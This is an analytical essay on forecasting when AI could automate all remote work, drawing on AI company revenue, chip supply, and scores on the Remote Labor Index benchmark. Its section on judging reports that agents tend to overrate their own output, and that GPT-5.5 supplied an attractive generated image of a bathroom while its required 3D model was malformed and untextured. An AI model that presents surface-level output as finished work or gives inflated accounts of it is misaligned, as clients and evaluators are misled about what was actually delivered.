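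The threshold measures payment for finished work, and AI companies' revenue is closer to that than chip sales are, so combining NVIDIA's revenue with a low capture share is especially awkward. With a $2 trillion threshold, NVIDIA's latest figures give a date of late 2028. But the matching threshold for a chip seller is lower. If chips took half of AI revenue, it would be $1 trillion, and NVIDIA would pass it around the end of 2027. That would show that data-centre owners expected enormous demand for AI, not that AI could do all remote work.

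OpenAI and Anthropic also account for only part of the industry's revenue. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had revenue of about $175 billion a year in June 2026. If that total tripled every year, it would reach $2 trillion around September 2028, about seven months before the two companies would. The industry-wide figure is in principle a better match for a threshold that covers payments for all AI work, but it is one firm's estimate and we can't check it against company accounts.

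Adding the series together would count some of the same spending more than once. Suppose an office pays $100 for a coding tool, and the tool's maker pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind it. Anthropic pays a cloud company $40 for computing power, and the cloud company spends $30 of that on NVIDIA chips. The four companies report $230 of revenue between them, but the office has spent only $100. Exponential View tries to remove this double counting from its total.

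A smaller version of the problem affects the OpenAI and Anthropic total. When customers buy access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share that the platform passes on, so the same sales produce a higher revenue figure for Anthropic. If correcting for this reduced the combined $105 billion by a fifth, the $2 trillion date would move by only about two and a half months.

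The two series are also not independent. OpenAI is a major customer for NVIDIA's chips, directly or through cloud companies. NVIDIA has provided $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, and it has signed $32 billion of agreements under which it sells hardware to cloud providers and can share in the rental income. If OpenAI's sales stayed below expectations for long enough, NVIDIA's would probably weaken too. Rapid growth in both series is therefore weaker evidence than the same growth in two separate industries would be.

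### Forecasting revenue from capability

Both naive extrapolations treat revenue as something that grows with time. In its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project treats it as something that grows with capability. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models that took different tests. The project found that the leading AI developer's revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. As a formula:

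future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The project put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. At that pace, revenue would grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years. The project expects this growth to slow soon and uses five- to sevenfold as its median for the current growth rate. It guesses how much revenue would signal the Automated Coder, then works out when the index will be high enough for that revenue.

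Unlike a plain time trend, the forecast can respond to changes in AI progress. The project's wider model predicts capability from the computing power and research that go into AI. If companies built data centres more slowly and the index gained only 10 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue would take 18 months instead of 12. If AI sped up its own development and the index gained 30 points a year, the same rise would take six months. A forecaster who extends revenue directly has to adjust the growth rate by hand to allow for either possibility.

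The project doesn't use this method to date the full automation of remote work, but we can apply it that way. Going from $105 billion to $2 trillion is a 19-fold increase, or about 19 points on the index. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same relationship, a gain of 15 points a year would bring it to $2 trillion in late 2027. If revenue instead grew sixfold each year, which is near the middle of the project's range, it would reach that level in spring 2028, a year earlier than if it tripled annually.

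These earlier dates depend on a relationship between revenue and the index that nobody has tested under different conditions. Both rose quickly over the same few years, so they would fit each other well even if neither caused the other. The project says that revenue may not keep growing exponentially with the index. Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave basically the same Automated Coder date as two others, based on coding uplift and on the length of tasks AI can complete. He chose the inputs by judgement before he saw the results, though the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

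A better test would be a period in which capability and revenue moved differently. OpenAI's autumn is a small example. Its sales surged after it released GPT-6, then stalled after a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, which supports the idea that better models bring in more money. But OpenAI had also cut prices aggressively and was competing with Anthropic for the same customers. A capability index would not capture price cuts or competition, and both can change a company's revenue within a quarter.

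## How the date moves when growth slows

Erdil's naive extrapolation gave about eight years to full automation, but his median estimate was about 20 years, largely because he expects revenue growth to slow. A mild slowdown adds a few years, but a slowdown only two or three times as steep adds decades.

### A formula for slowing growth

Erdil measures the slowdown by how much the growth rate falls each time revenue doubles. Suppose the rate starts at 60% a year and the slowdown per doubling is 30%. The rate is then 42% once revenue has doubled, and about 29% once it has doubled again. The time needed to reach a threshold is

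years = ((threshold ÷ current level)^a − 1) ÷ (a × g), where a = −log₂(1 − d)

Here d is the slowdown per doubling, written as a fraction, and g is the continuous growth rate at the start (0.69 for revenue that is doubling yearly). If x is the multiple by which revenue has grown so far, revenue has doubled log₂(x) times, and each doubling has multiplied the growth rate by 1 − d. The rate is therefore g × (1 − d)^log₂(x), which equals g × x^(−a). Adding up the time revenue takes to pass through each level on its way to the threshold gives the formula.

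If d is zero, a is also zero, and the formula can't be used as written because it divides zero by zero. But as d shrinks towards zero, the answer approaches ln(threshold ÷ current level) ÷ g, which is the naive extrapolation. If d is 50%, a is 1 and every doubling of revenue halves its percentage growth rate, so revenue rises by the same number of dollars each year. If d is 30%, revenue eventually grows roughly with the square of time.

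The table applies the formula to three sets of 2025 inputs: Erdil's, Erdil's with Greenblatt's lower revenue threshold, and Greenblatt's own.

| Slowdown per doubling | NVIDIA to $20 trillion (127-fold, doubling yearly at first) | NVIDIA to $2 trillion (13-fold, doubling yearly at first) | AI companies to $2 trillion (100-fold, tripling yearly at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 years | 3.7 years | 4.2 years |
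| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 17 | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| 30% | 31 | 7.6 | 17 |
| 50% | 182 | 17 | 90 |

The later doublings take up most of the time. With Erdil's inputs and a 30% slowdown, the first doubling takes 1.2 years, the fourth takes 3.5 and the seventh about 10.

This makes the choice of threshold and the assumed capture share matter much more than they did under steady growth. Doubling the threshold to $40 trillion would delay the date by one year in Erdil's naive extrapolation, but by almost 15 years in the version with a 30% slowdown. Assuming that AI companies capture only 10% of the value of their work brings the date forward by 3.3 years in the naive version and by more than 23 years in the version with the slowdown.

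### Does any slowdown mean decades?

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not his conclusion, because assuming any slowdown would give a timeline of several decades. This is wrong on the inputs above, where a 10% slowdown gives 10 years and a 20% slowdown gives 17. The timeline passes 20 years only at a slowdown of about 23%, or about 32% on Greenblatt's inputs.

The 30% figure doesn't reproduce Erdil's median either. It gives 31 years, or 2056 counting from early 2025, which is about a decade later than his date. He did not state the starting level or growth rate of his curve. If it started from NVIDIA's growth over the full fiscal year, 114%, it would reach $20 trillion in 28 years. To reach that level in 20 years, revenue would have to nearly triple each year at the start.

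Erdil's median doesn't have to match the curve he finds most plausible, so the two may be consistent. He allowed for some futures in which growth speeds up, and he had a separate argument from computing power that pointed to about 20 years. We therefore can't recover his median from the revenue argument alone. His 30% chance of full automation within ten years is easier to interpret. If the slowdown were the only uncertain input, it would mean a 30% chance that the slowdown per doubling is below about 10%.

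Erdil chose 30% as an intermediate case between exponential and linear growth. He noted that NVIDIA's annualised revenue had risen linearly since early 2023, by roughly $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, it would take almost 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he considered clearly too pessimistic. Growth then sped up, and between January 2025 and October 2026 NVIDIA added an average of about $44 billion of annualised revenue per quarter.

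### The internet precedent

Erdil's main historical example is the internet. He estimates that the worldwide revenue of internet companies grew from less than $1 billion to $800 billion in the 1990s, doubling every year on average. Since 2000 it has doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation, so growth slowed to about a tenth of its earlier rate.

The example shows that an industry can stop growing rapidly long before it takes over the economy. The figures fit a sudden break in growth better than a steady slowdown of 30% per doubling. If growth had slowed that much at each of the ten doublings in the 1990s, the rate would have fallen by 97% before the decade ended, and revenue could not have reached $800 billion by 2000.

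If AI follows the same pattern, the date depends mostly on when growth slows. Suppose NVIDIA's revenue doubles every year from $157 billion until it reaches $800 billion, then doubles only once a decade. It would take 49 years in total to reach $20 trillion. If growth slowed at $5 trillion instead, it would take 25 years, and if growth never slowed, it would take seven. Before any slowdown, a forecaster would see the same yearly doubling in all three cases.

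Erdil expects AI's growth to speed up again, unlike the internet's, which stayed slow. He thinks that once AI has automated much of the economy, the extra output will pay for more chips, factories and research. But he expects this only after broad automation, so it does little to bring full automation of remote work closer.

### Company base rates

Growth usually slows sooner in individual companies than in whole industries. McKinsey's *Grow fast or die slow* covers about 3,000 software and internet-services companies, of which only 17 reached $4 billion in revenue while remaining independent. About 85% of the fastest growers couldn't maintain their growth rates, and fewer than a quarter of those ever regained them.

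Using data from the investor ICONIQ, the research firm Exponential View estimated that once fast-growing software companies pass $50 million in revenue, their growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half with each doubling. That is steeper than Erdil's 30%. Applying that range to his inputs would put full automation 39 to 182 years away.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that this kind of slowing should be the baseline assumption for AI revenue. He also points out that base rates alone can't answer the question. No startup's revenue has ever grown to match world GDP, so base rates taken literally would imply that AI revenue never will. The slowdown formula has the opposite fault, because revenue that follows it always reaches the threshold eventually. If the market for AI has a ceiling below the threshold, the formula will still give a date for reaching it, and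 that date will be wrong.

Large companies offer a closer comparison than startups. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for US companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue in less than a decade, and found seven over the past fifty years:

| Company | Years from $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| NVIDIA, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
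| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |

Outside the US, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five years. OpenAI projected in 2025 that it would take about three. Very few companies with revenue above $10 billion have doubled it within a year. NVIDIA did so twice. The drug maker Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere each did so once, but their revenue then leveled off and fell.

In late 2025, OpenAI was telling investors to expect historic growth, but its projections still included a slowdown. The company expected its revenue to multiply by 2.3 in 2026, by 2 in 2027 and by 1.6 in 2028. Fitting the formula to those numbers gives a slowdown of about 25% per doubling, which is close to Erdil's 30% and is the kind of slowdown that produces long timelines.

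By August 2026, though, a forecaster who relied on these base rates would have been badly wrong. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $10 billion to over $100 billion in about a year and a half. Two companies' run rates aren't strictly comparable with one company's annual revenue, but that mismatch is too small to explain the difference in speed.

Company records are also an imperfect guide because they reflect both a market's growth and competition within it. The revenue threshold applies to the whole industry, so the internet precedent is a better match, even though it is only one case.

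### Better products or more customers

Revenue from a new product usually follows an S-curve. It grows slowly at first, then quickly as most customers adopt the product, then slowly again when few are left to win over. Greenblatt accepted this pattern but thought it applied less to AI, because AI revenue had grown mostly through improvements in the technology. A better model can do work that the previous one couldn't, which brings in new potential customers. He saw no particular reason for this to slow unless investment or computing power ran out. Still, he thought it only about 35% likely that AI would account for a fifth of US GDP before 2030, with AI revenue growing at least exponentially until then.

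You and Bye suggest that AI's growth may be a series of S-curves stacked on top of each other. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then took it to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents started another surge around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Growth may slow again as programmers finish adopting these agents. Another surge would then depend on AI gaining further abilities, such as handling large projects alone or doing office work outside programming.

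A slowdown measured over a few months is weak evidence, because a pause between two S-curves is easy to mistake for the end of growth. In April 2026, Semafor reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate of around $25 billion implied only 19% growth for the year, after revenue had tripled in 2025. By August the run rate was over $40 billion.

Customers adopt technology gradually, so revenue can keep growing after AI stops improving, and rising revenue doesn't prove that progress is continuing. You and Bye think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and capabilities then freeze, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, which is half of Greenblatt's threshold. If AI companies capture less of the value than he assumes, the threshold would be lower, and AI that can't do all remote work might come close to it.

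### Limits on supply

AI companies can't sell more work than their chips can perform. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand. At that point, Anthropic could have grown faster with more computing power.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the AI computing power operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock roughly tripled. If both rates continued from a combined share of 20%, the companies would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

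Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed once. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

Once AI companies had used up this headroom, they would have to more than double their spending on chips and data centres each year to keep computing power growing fourfold a year, even allowing for better chips. You expects that spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. He thinks it could keep doubling from there only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. He does not expect progress to stop, because even with constant spending, companies would still add chips every year, and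 each generation of chips would be better than the last.

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components in the latest estimate, up from 52% in early 2024. Better hardware design has offset some of the pressure from memory costs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on raw computing power would therefore have underestimated how much work the chips could do.

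Analysts disagree about whether money will run out first. The Information reported that capital was emerging as the main bottleneck. It cited an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. It also cited a projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would require nearly $7 trillion of investment. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that five of the largest cloud and technology companies would soon spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in.

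Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cites deals that raised nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Anthropic had announced the programme when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion, but demanded 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that was unprotected and would be repaid last.

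These deals show that investors will lend an AI company far more than it currently earns. But they were lending against future growth, with help from suppliers who profit from every chip sold. If AI revenue grew more slowly than expected for a year or two, lenders would probably ask for higher interest rates or stronger guarantees. AI companies would then buy fewer chips, which would slow their growth further.

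A shortage of electricity or buildings can delay growth even when money is available. Epoch AI points out in the same analysis that an empty plot of land cannot replace a site with a large power connection, permits and construction under way. Anthropic's programme used five sites so that several developers could build at once.

AI developers or governments could also slow progress deliberately, for example by pausing the training of new models for safety reasons. A short pause is different from a falling growth rate. If all growth stopped for three months and then resumed at its previous rate, full automation would come three months later. Revenue growth might not stop at all, since companies could keep selling their existing models and use idle training chips to serve customers. A lasting ban on more capable models would matter much more, because revenue could grow only by spreading existing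 models to more users and finding new uses for them.

### Revenue per chip

Supply limits matter less if each chip generates more revenue. Erdil doubted that revenue per H100-equivalent would rise far above $10,000 a year before AI had automated the economy, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it fell by 2030.

More recent figures let us check this for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each company used, and You and Bye give their run rates. Dividing one by the other gives:

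| | Run rate | H100-equivalents used | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | $5.5 billion | 386,000 | $14,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $21 billion | 1.74 million | $12,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.19 million | $8,000 |
| Both, end of 2025 | $30 billion | 2.93 million | $10,000 |

This combined figure matches Erdil's almost exactly, although his covered the whole industry's chips and revenue. The combined figure could plausibly be from about $8,000 to $14,000, because the chip estimates are uncertain. OpenAI's models improved a great deal during 2025, but its revenue per chip did not rise.

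Revenue per chip has probably risen since December. If the two companies' computing power was growing fourfold a year in 2026, as You expected, they had about 7 million H100-equivalents by August. Their run rate of $105 billion would then be $15,000 per H100-equivalent, up 50%. This estimate is rough because the number of chips is a forecast.

Anthropic's spending shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent around $3 billion, $6 billion and $10 billion on computing in the first three quarters of 2026. Anthropic earned between $1.60 and $1.90 in revenue for each of those dollars, with no clear trend. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, so revenue per chip may have risen even though revenue per dollar held steady.

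Earning $20 trillion at $10,000 per chip would take a hundred times the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. If the stock grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach that size in five years. But chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending on them would have to grow about 1.9-fold annually, reaching roughly $20 trillion a year by the end of 2030. The chips would then cost as much each year as they earned. Either growth in the number of chips slows well before that, or each chip has to earn much more.

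The Dwarkesh Podcast published an estimate that if an H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the market price at the time. At that price, only 80 million chips would earn $20 trillion a year. The price would probably fall as companies deployed millions of artificial engineers, though the article raises doubts about how far, and most remote workers earn much less than software engineers. Even so, revenue per chip could rise several-fold soon after AI became able to do expensive work unaided. The constant $10,000 per chip describes AI that can't yet do that, so it is a poor guide to the years just before full automation.

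### Computing power and human brains

Erdil's separate check uses computing power instead of revenue. He expects that when AI first becomes able to do all remote work, it will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who now do it. He therefore asked when the computing power of the world's AI chips would exceed that of the world's human brains.

He measured computing power in FLOP, or floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic. He estimated that if chips keep improving at their present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year, or about 10²⁶ FLOP per second. He put a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 8 billion brains come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. The chips would have about 12 times as much computing power as all the brains, a figure he rounded to ten.

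His arithmetic is right, but the 20-year result depends on how quickly spending rises. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, AI would match the brains after about ten and a half years if the world spent $10 trillion a year throughout, and after about 19 years if it spent $1 trillion a year, which is close to the present level. The method therefore gives a range from the mid-2030s to the mid-2040s.

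The 30% rate is reasonably close to the rate of improvement in recent chips. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, which came out about three years earlier.

A larger problem is that Erdil counted every brain in the world, although his argument is about remote workers. Suppose 500 million of them work 40 hours a week. AI can run all 168 hours of the week, so it would need to match about 120 million brains, not 8 billion. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same as Erdil's estimate for one brain, so this would take about 120 million H100-equivalents.

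The world could have that many within a few years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, projected that the stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents that year to 100 million by the end of 2027. The estimate of 20 million for the end of 2025 is close to that path. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from the supply of memory. It estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones.

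These figures suggest that a shortage of computing power wouldn't by itself delay full automation for 20 years if AI used computing power as efficiently as people do. They don't show whether the agents could do the work. Erdil thinks AI might be less efficient at first, because AI models need more examples than people do to learn something, and agents use far more computing power per task than chatbots do. Companies also need many of their chips for research and training, which took up about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

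The estimate of the brain's computing power is also uncertain. If AI needed ten times as much computing power to do a person's job as Erdil assumed, then at constant spending, chip improvements would take about nine more years to make up the difference.

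## What tests on real remote projects show

Revenue and chip counts are only indirect evidence of what work AI can do. Erdil wrote in April 2025 that no benchmark captured the ability to automate remote work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, released the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark meant to fill that gap. It gives AI agents 240 projects that professionals have already completed. Its main score is the automation rate, the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

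### How the index works

Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. An agent might have to build a 3D model of earbuds from photographs and animate five product videos, or draw a floor plan and furniture layouts from a scanned plan. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours. The professionals reported these figures themselves.

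Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. There is no partial credit. If the professional's work has minor flaws, the evaluators allow similar ones in the AI's.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The researchers left out work that involves dealing with a client (such as tutoring), working in a team or physical labour. They also left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, and anything that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser. The remaining projects are mostly video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and similar work.

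These exclusions bias the score in both directions. Leaving out clients and colleagues probably makes AI look more capable than it is. But the researchers also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and this exclusion makes AI look less capable. So an automation rate of 15% does not mean that AI can do 15% of all remote work, and the true share could be higher or lower.

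### The scores so far

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard publishes percentages, from which we can work out the number of projects:

| Agent | Results published | Projects completed, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 10 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 20 | 8.3% |
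| Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 38 | 15.8% |

Manus is an agent product, GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model, and the other three are Anthropic models. The leaderboard has no scores for later models such as Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

Fable 5 initially scored 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The final score of 15.8% implies that it completed three of those 22.

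Fable 5 still failed five projects out of six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three examples of Fable 5's work and concludes that a client would accept none of them. One project was to make a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude.

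The automation rate also counts a $50 project and a $5,000 project equally. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for only $1,720, or 1.2%, of the $143,991 that professionals had charged for the full set. A forecaster interested in wages would want the second percentage.

### Turning two scores into a date

Between the end of October 2025 and the end of June 2026, the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, or about 1.7 percentage points a month. At this pace, it would reach 100% after another 51 months, in September 2030.

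A straight line is a strange choice for a percentage, though, because it would carry on past 100%. Forecasters usually prefer a logistic curve, an S-curve that levels off at 100%. It assumes that the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, multiply by the same factor in each period. Manus had 6 successes and 234 failures, so its odds were 1 to 39. Fable 5 had 38 successes and 202 failures, or 1 to 5.3. The odds therefore rose 7.3-fold in eight months, a continuous growth rate of about 0.25 a month. The time to any later score is

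months to go = ln(target odds ÷ current odds) ÷ monthly growth rate of the odds

This is the formula for extrapolating revenue, with odds in place of revenue. The curve reaches a score of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) after 6.7 months, in January 2027, and a score of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) after 18.6 months, in January 2028.

Other curves fit the two scores equally well:

| Curve | Score at end of November 2026 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 95% |
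|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 24% | March 2028 | June 2030 |
| Logistic | 39% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 60% | 34% | Spring 2027 | Never |
| Constant percentage growth | 50% | November 2026 | February 2027 |

All four curves pass exactly through 2.5% and 15.8%, so we can't determine which is right from those two scores. Constant percentage growth must fail soon, since it gives more than 100% by March 2027. The levelling off at 60% would occur if the other 40% of projects needed something that AI isn't getting better at, such as playing a video game in real time to test it. A forecaster couldn't predict that from the early scores alone.

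By mid-February 2026 the straight line would have been at 8.3% and the ordinary logistic curve at 5.8%, but Opus 4.6's February score was 4.17%. This suggests that progress has been speeding up, although changes to the test between February and the summer could have produced the same pattern.

The scores are also uncertain because 240 projects is a small sample. The leaderboard has no margins of error, but if we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1% to 5% for Manus and 12% to 21% for Fable 5. With this uncertainty included, the logistic curve could reach 50% between November 2026 and August 2027, and 95% between July 2027 and May 2029. The straight line could reach 100% between May 2029 and August 2033.

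Even these ranges don't account for which models happened to be available. The Center for AI Safety published the scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together. Without Fable 5, the best score would have been 8.3%. The straight line would have reached 100% in December 2036, six years later than it does with Fable 5 included, and the logistic curve would have reached 95% in April 2029. Fable 5's score was nearly missing, because the evaluators lost access to the model before they had finished with it.

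For a leading model tested at the end of November 2026, the straight line projects a score of 24% and the logistic curve 39%, with a margin of error of about six points on either. A score near one of those numbers would be strong evidence against the other projection, but much weaker evidence about whether scores will eventually level off.

### Changes to the test

The calculation above treats the two scores as results from the same test, but the conditions changed a lot between them:

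| | Launch | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 1 hour by default for the desktop agent | 24 hours |
| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Agent software | Scale AI's desktop agent, the open-source OpenHands, or the developer's own product | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with added control of a desktop |
| Review before submission | No separate reviewer | A second AI agent acts as critic |

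The software around a model can greatly affect its score. At launch, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through typed commands and two when it controlled a graphical desktop. By mid-2026, the agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip for projects that needed one.

The critic was another important addition, because agents tend to overrate their own output. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. This should catch many of the failures seen at launch, when about 18% of the AI's deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much.

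Some evidence suggests that the longer time limit and better software didn't do much by themselves. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, report that the research team had already made major upgrades of this kind before it tested Opus 4.5, which scored only 3.75%. Manus, which had the highest score at launch, ran in its own product, not in the research team's software. Most of the later rise must therefore come from better models, the critic, larger budgets or a mixture of these.

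Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but it didn't buy three times the work because the model also costs more per token (a short piece of text). The Center for AI Safety set the budgets so that most attempts would finish before reaching the cap.

If the best launch model would have scored 5% instead of 2.5% under the new conditions, the straight line would reach 100% in September 2031, and the logistic curve would reach 95% around the end of November 2028. Both dates are about a year later than before, because more of the apparent progress would have come from the change in test conditions.

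The gains from the new agent software are real, since clients can use it too, but some can happen only once. Raising a time limit from one hour to 24 may let agents finish projects that were running out of time, but raising it again to 24 days would probably let them finish few more. However, the latest scores may still be too low, because agents have to use free substitutes on a Linux desktop that can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360.

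Cost also limits how useful these results are to a client. Trying Fable 5 before hiring a freelancer would save about $100 per project, before the costs of running it and checking its work. This estimate uses the average project price of $633 and the 15.8% success rate, and assumes the model succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. Each attempt can cost up to $150, though most cost less, and someone has to check the result, so the saving could easily disappear. A higher success rate or a cheaper model would change this quickly.

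### Human and automated judges

The index relies on human evaluators, who agreed with each other 94.4% of the time at launch. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because when almost every project fails, evaluators can agree by failing everything.

The researchers therefore checked every success themselves. They also re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects for work that evaluators had wrongly rejected and found none. With 95% confidence, a sample of that size only rules out a wrongful rejection rate above 5.8%, so the true launch score could still have been about 8%. There's no particular reason to think it was that high, but when scores are this low, small errors in judging have a large effect on the growth rate.

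Judging will probably get harder as AI improves. Evaluators spent about 11 minutes on each comparison at launch, partly because the AI's mistakes were often obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to take longer and disagree more often as the work approaches professional quality.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. It adjusted the agent's standards until its pass rate on four earlier models roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%, then had it judge two newer models:

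| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed two to three times as much of the new work as people did. It probably had the same trouble with professional software as the agents it was judging. For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. Its 3D model was malformed and had no textures, but a judge would have to open the model to see this.

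An error like this would badly distort a forecast. A logistic curve from the launch score through the human score for Opus 4.8 reaches 50% in October 2027, but using the automated score moves that date ten months earlier, to December 2026. Any benchmark that uses AI to judge complicated work could have the same problem, and the error would look like rapid progress.

### Task length and difficulty

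Another popular way to forecast automation is to track the length of tasks AI can complete. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. A forecaster might expect a model with a 12-hour time horizon to complete about half the projects on the Remote Labor Index, since the median project takes a person 11.5 hours.

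But this works only if longer tasks are harder for AI. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, success rates did not fall as the projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Current models can't transcribe music well, although a skilled professional can do it quickly. They can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. So a trend in task length may be a good guide to progress in coding, where METR's approach fits better, but not to when AI will be able to do remote work in general.

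Even within computing, results from real workplaces can differ from benchmark trends. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October, the length of research tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extending METR's trend would imply.

### Other tests of professional work

The Remote Labor Index gives a low estimate of AI's abilities compared with some other tests. Brand and Burnham compared it with two others in February 2026:

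| Test | Work covered | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare AI's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. The closely related GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks, but on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. A forecast based on GDPval would therefore have put full automation much closer than one based on the Remote Labor Index.

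Part of the difference is the type of output. GDPval's tasks mostly require text and office documents, which AI handles much better than video or 3D models. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of the three but much harder for AI than GDPval's, partly because APEX-Agents used AI to make them more difficult. It also places the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones.

OpenAI has since developed a follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test. OpenAI runs the test internally and its tasks are different, so we can't add those points to the 74%.

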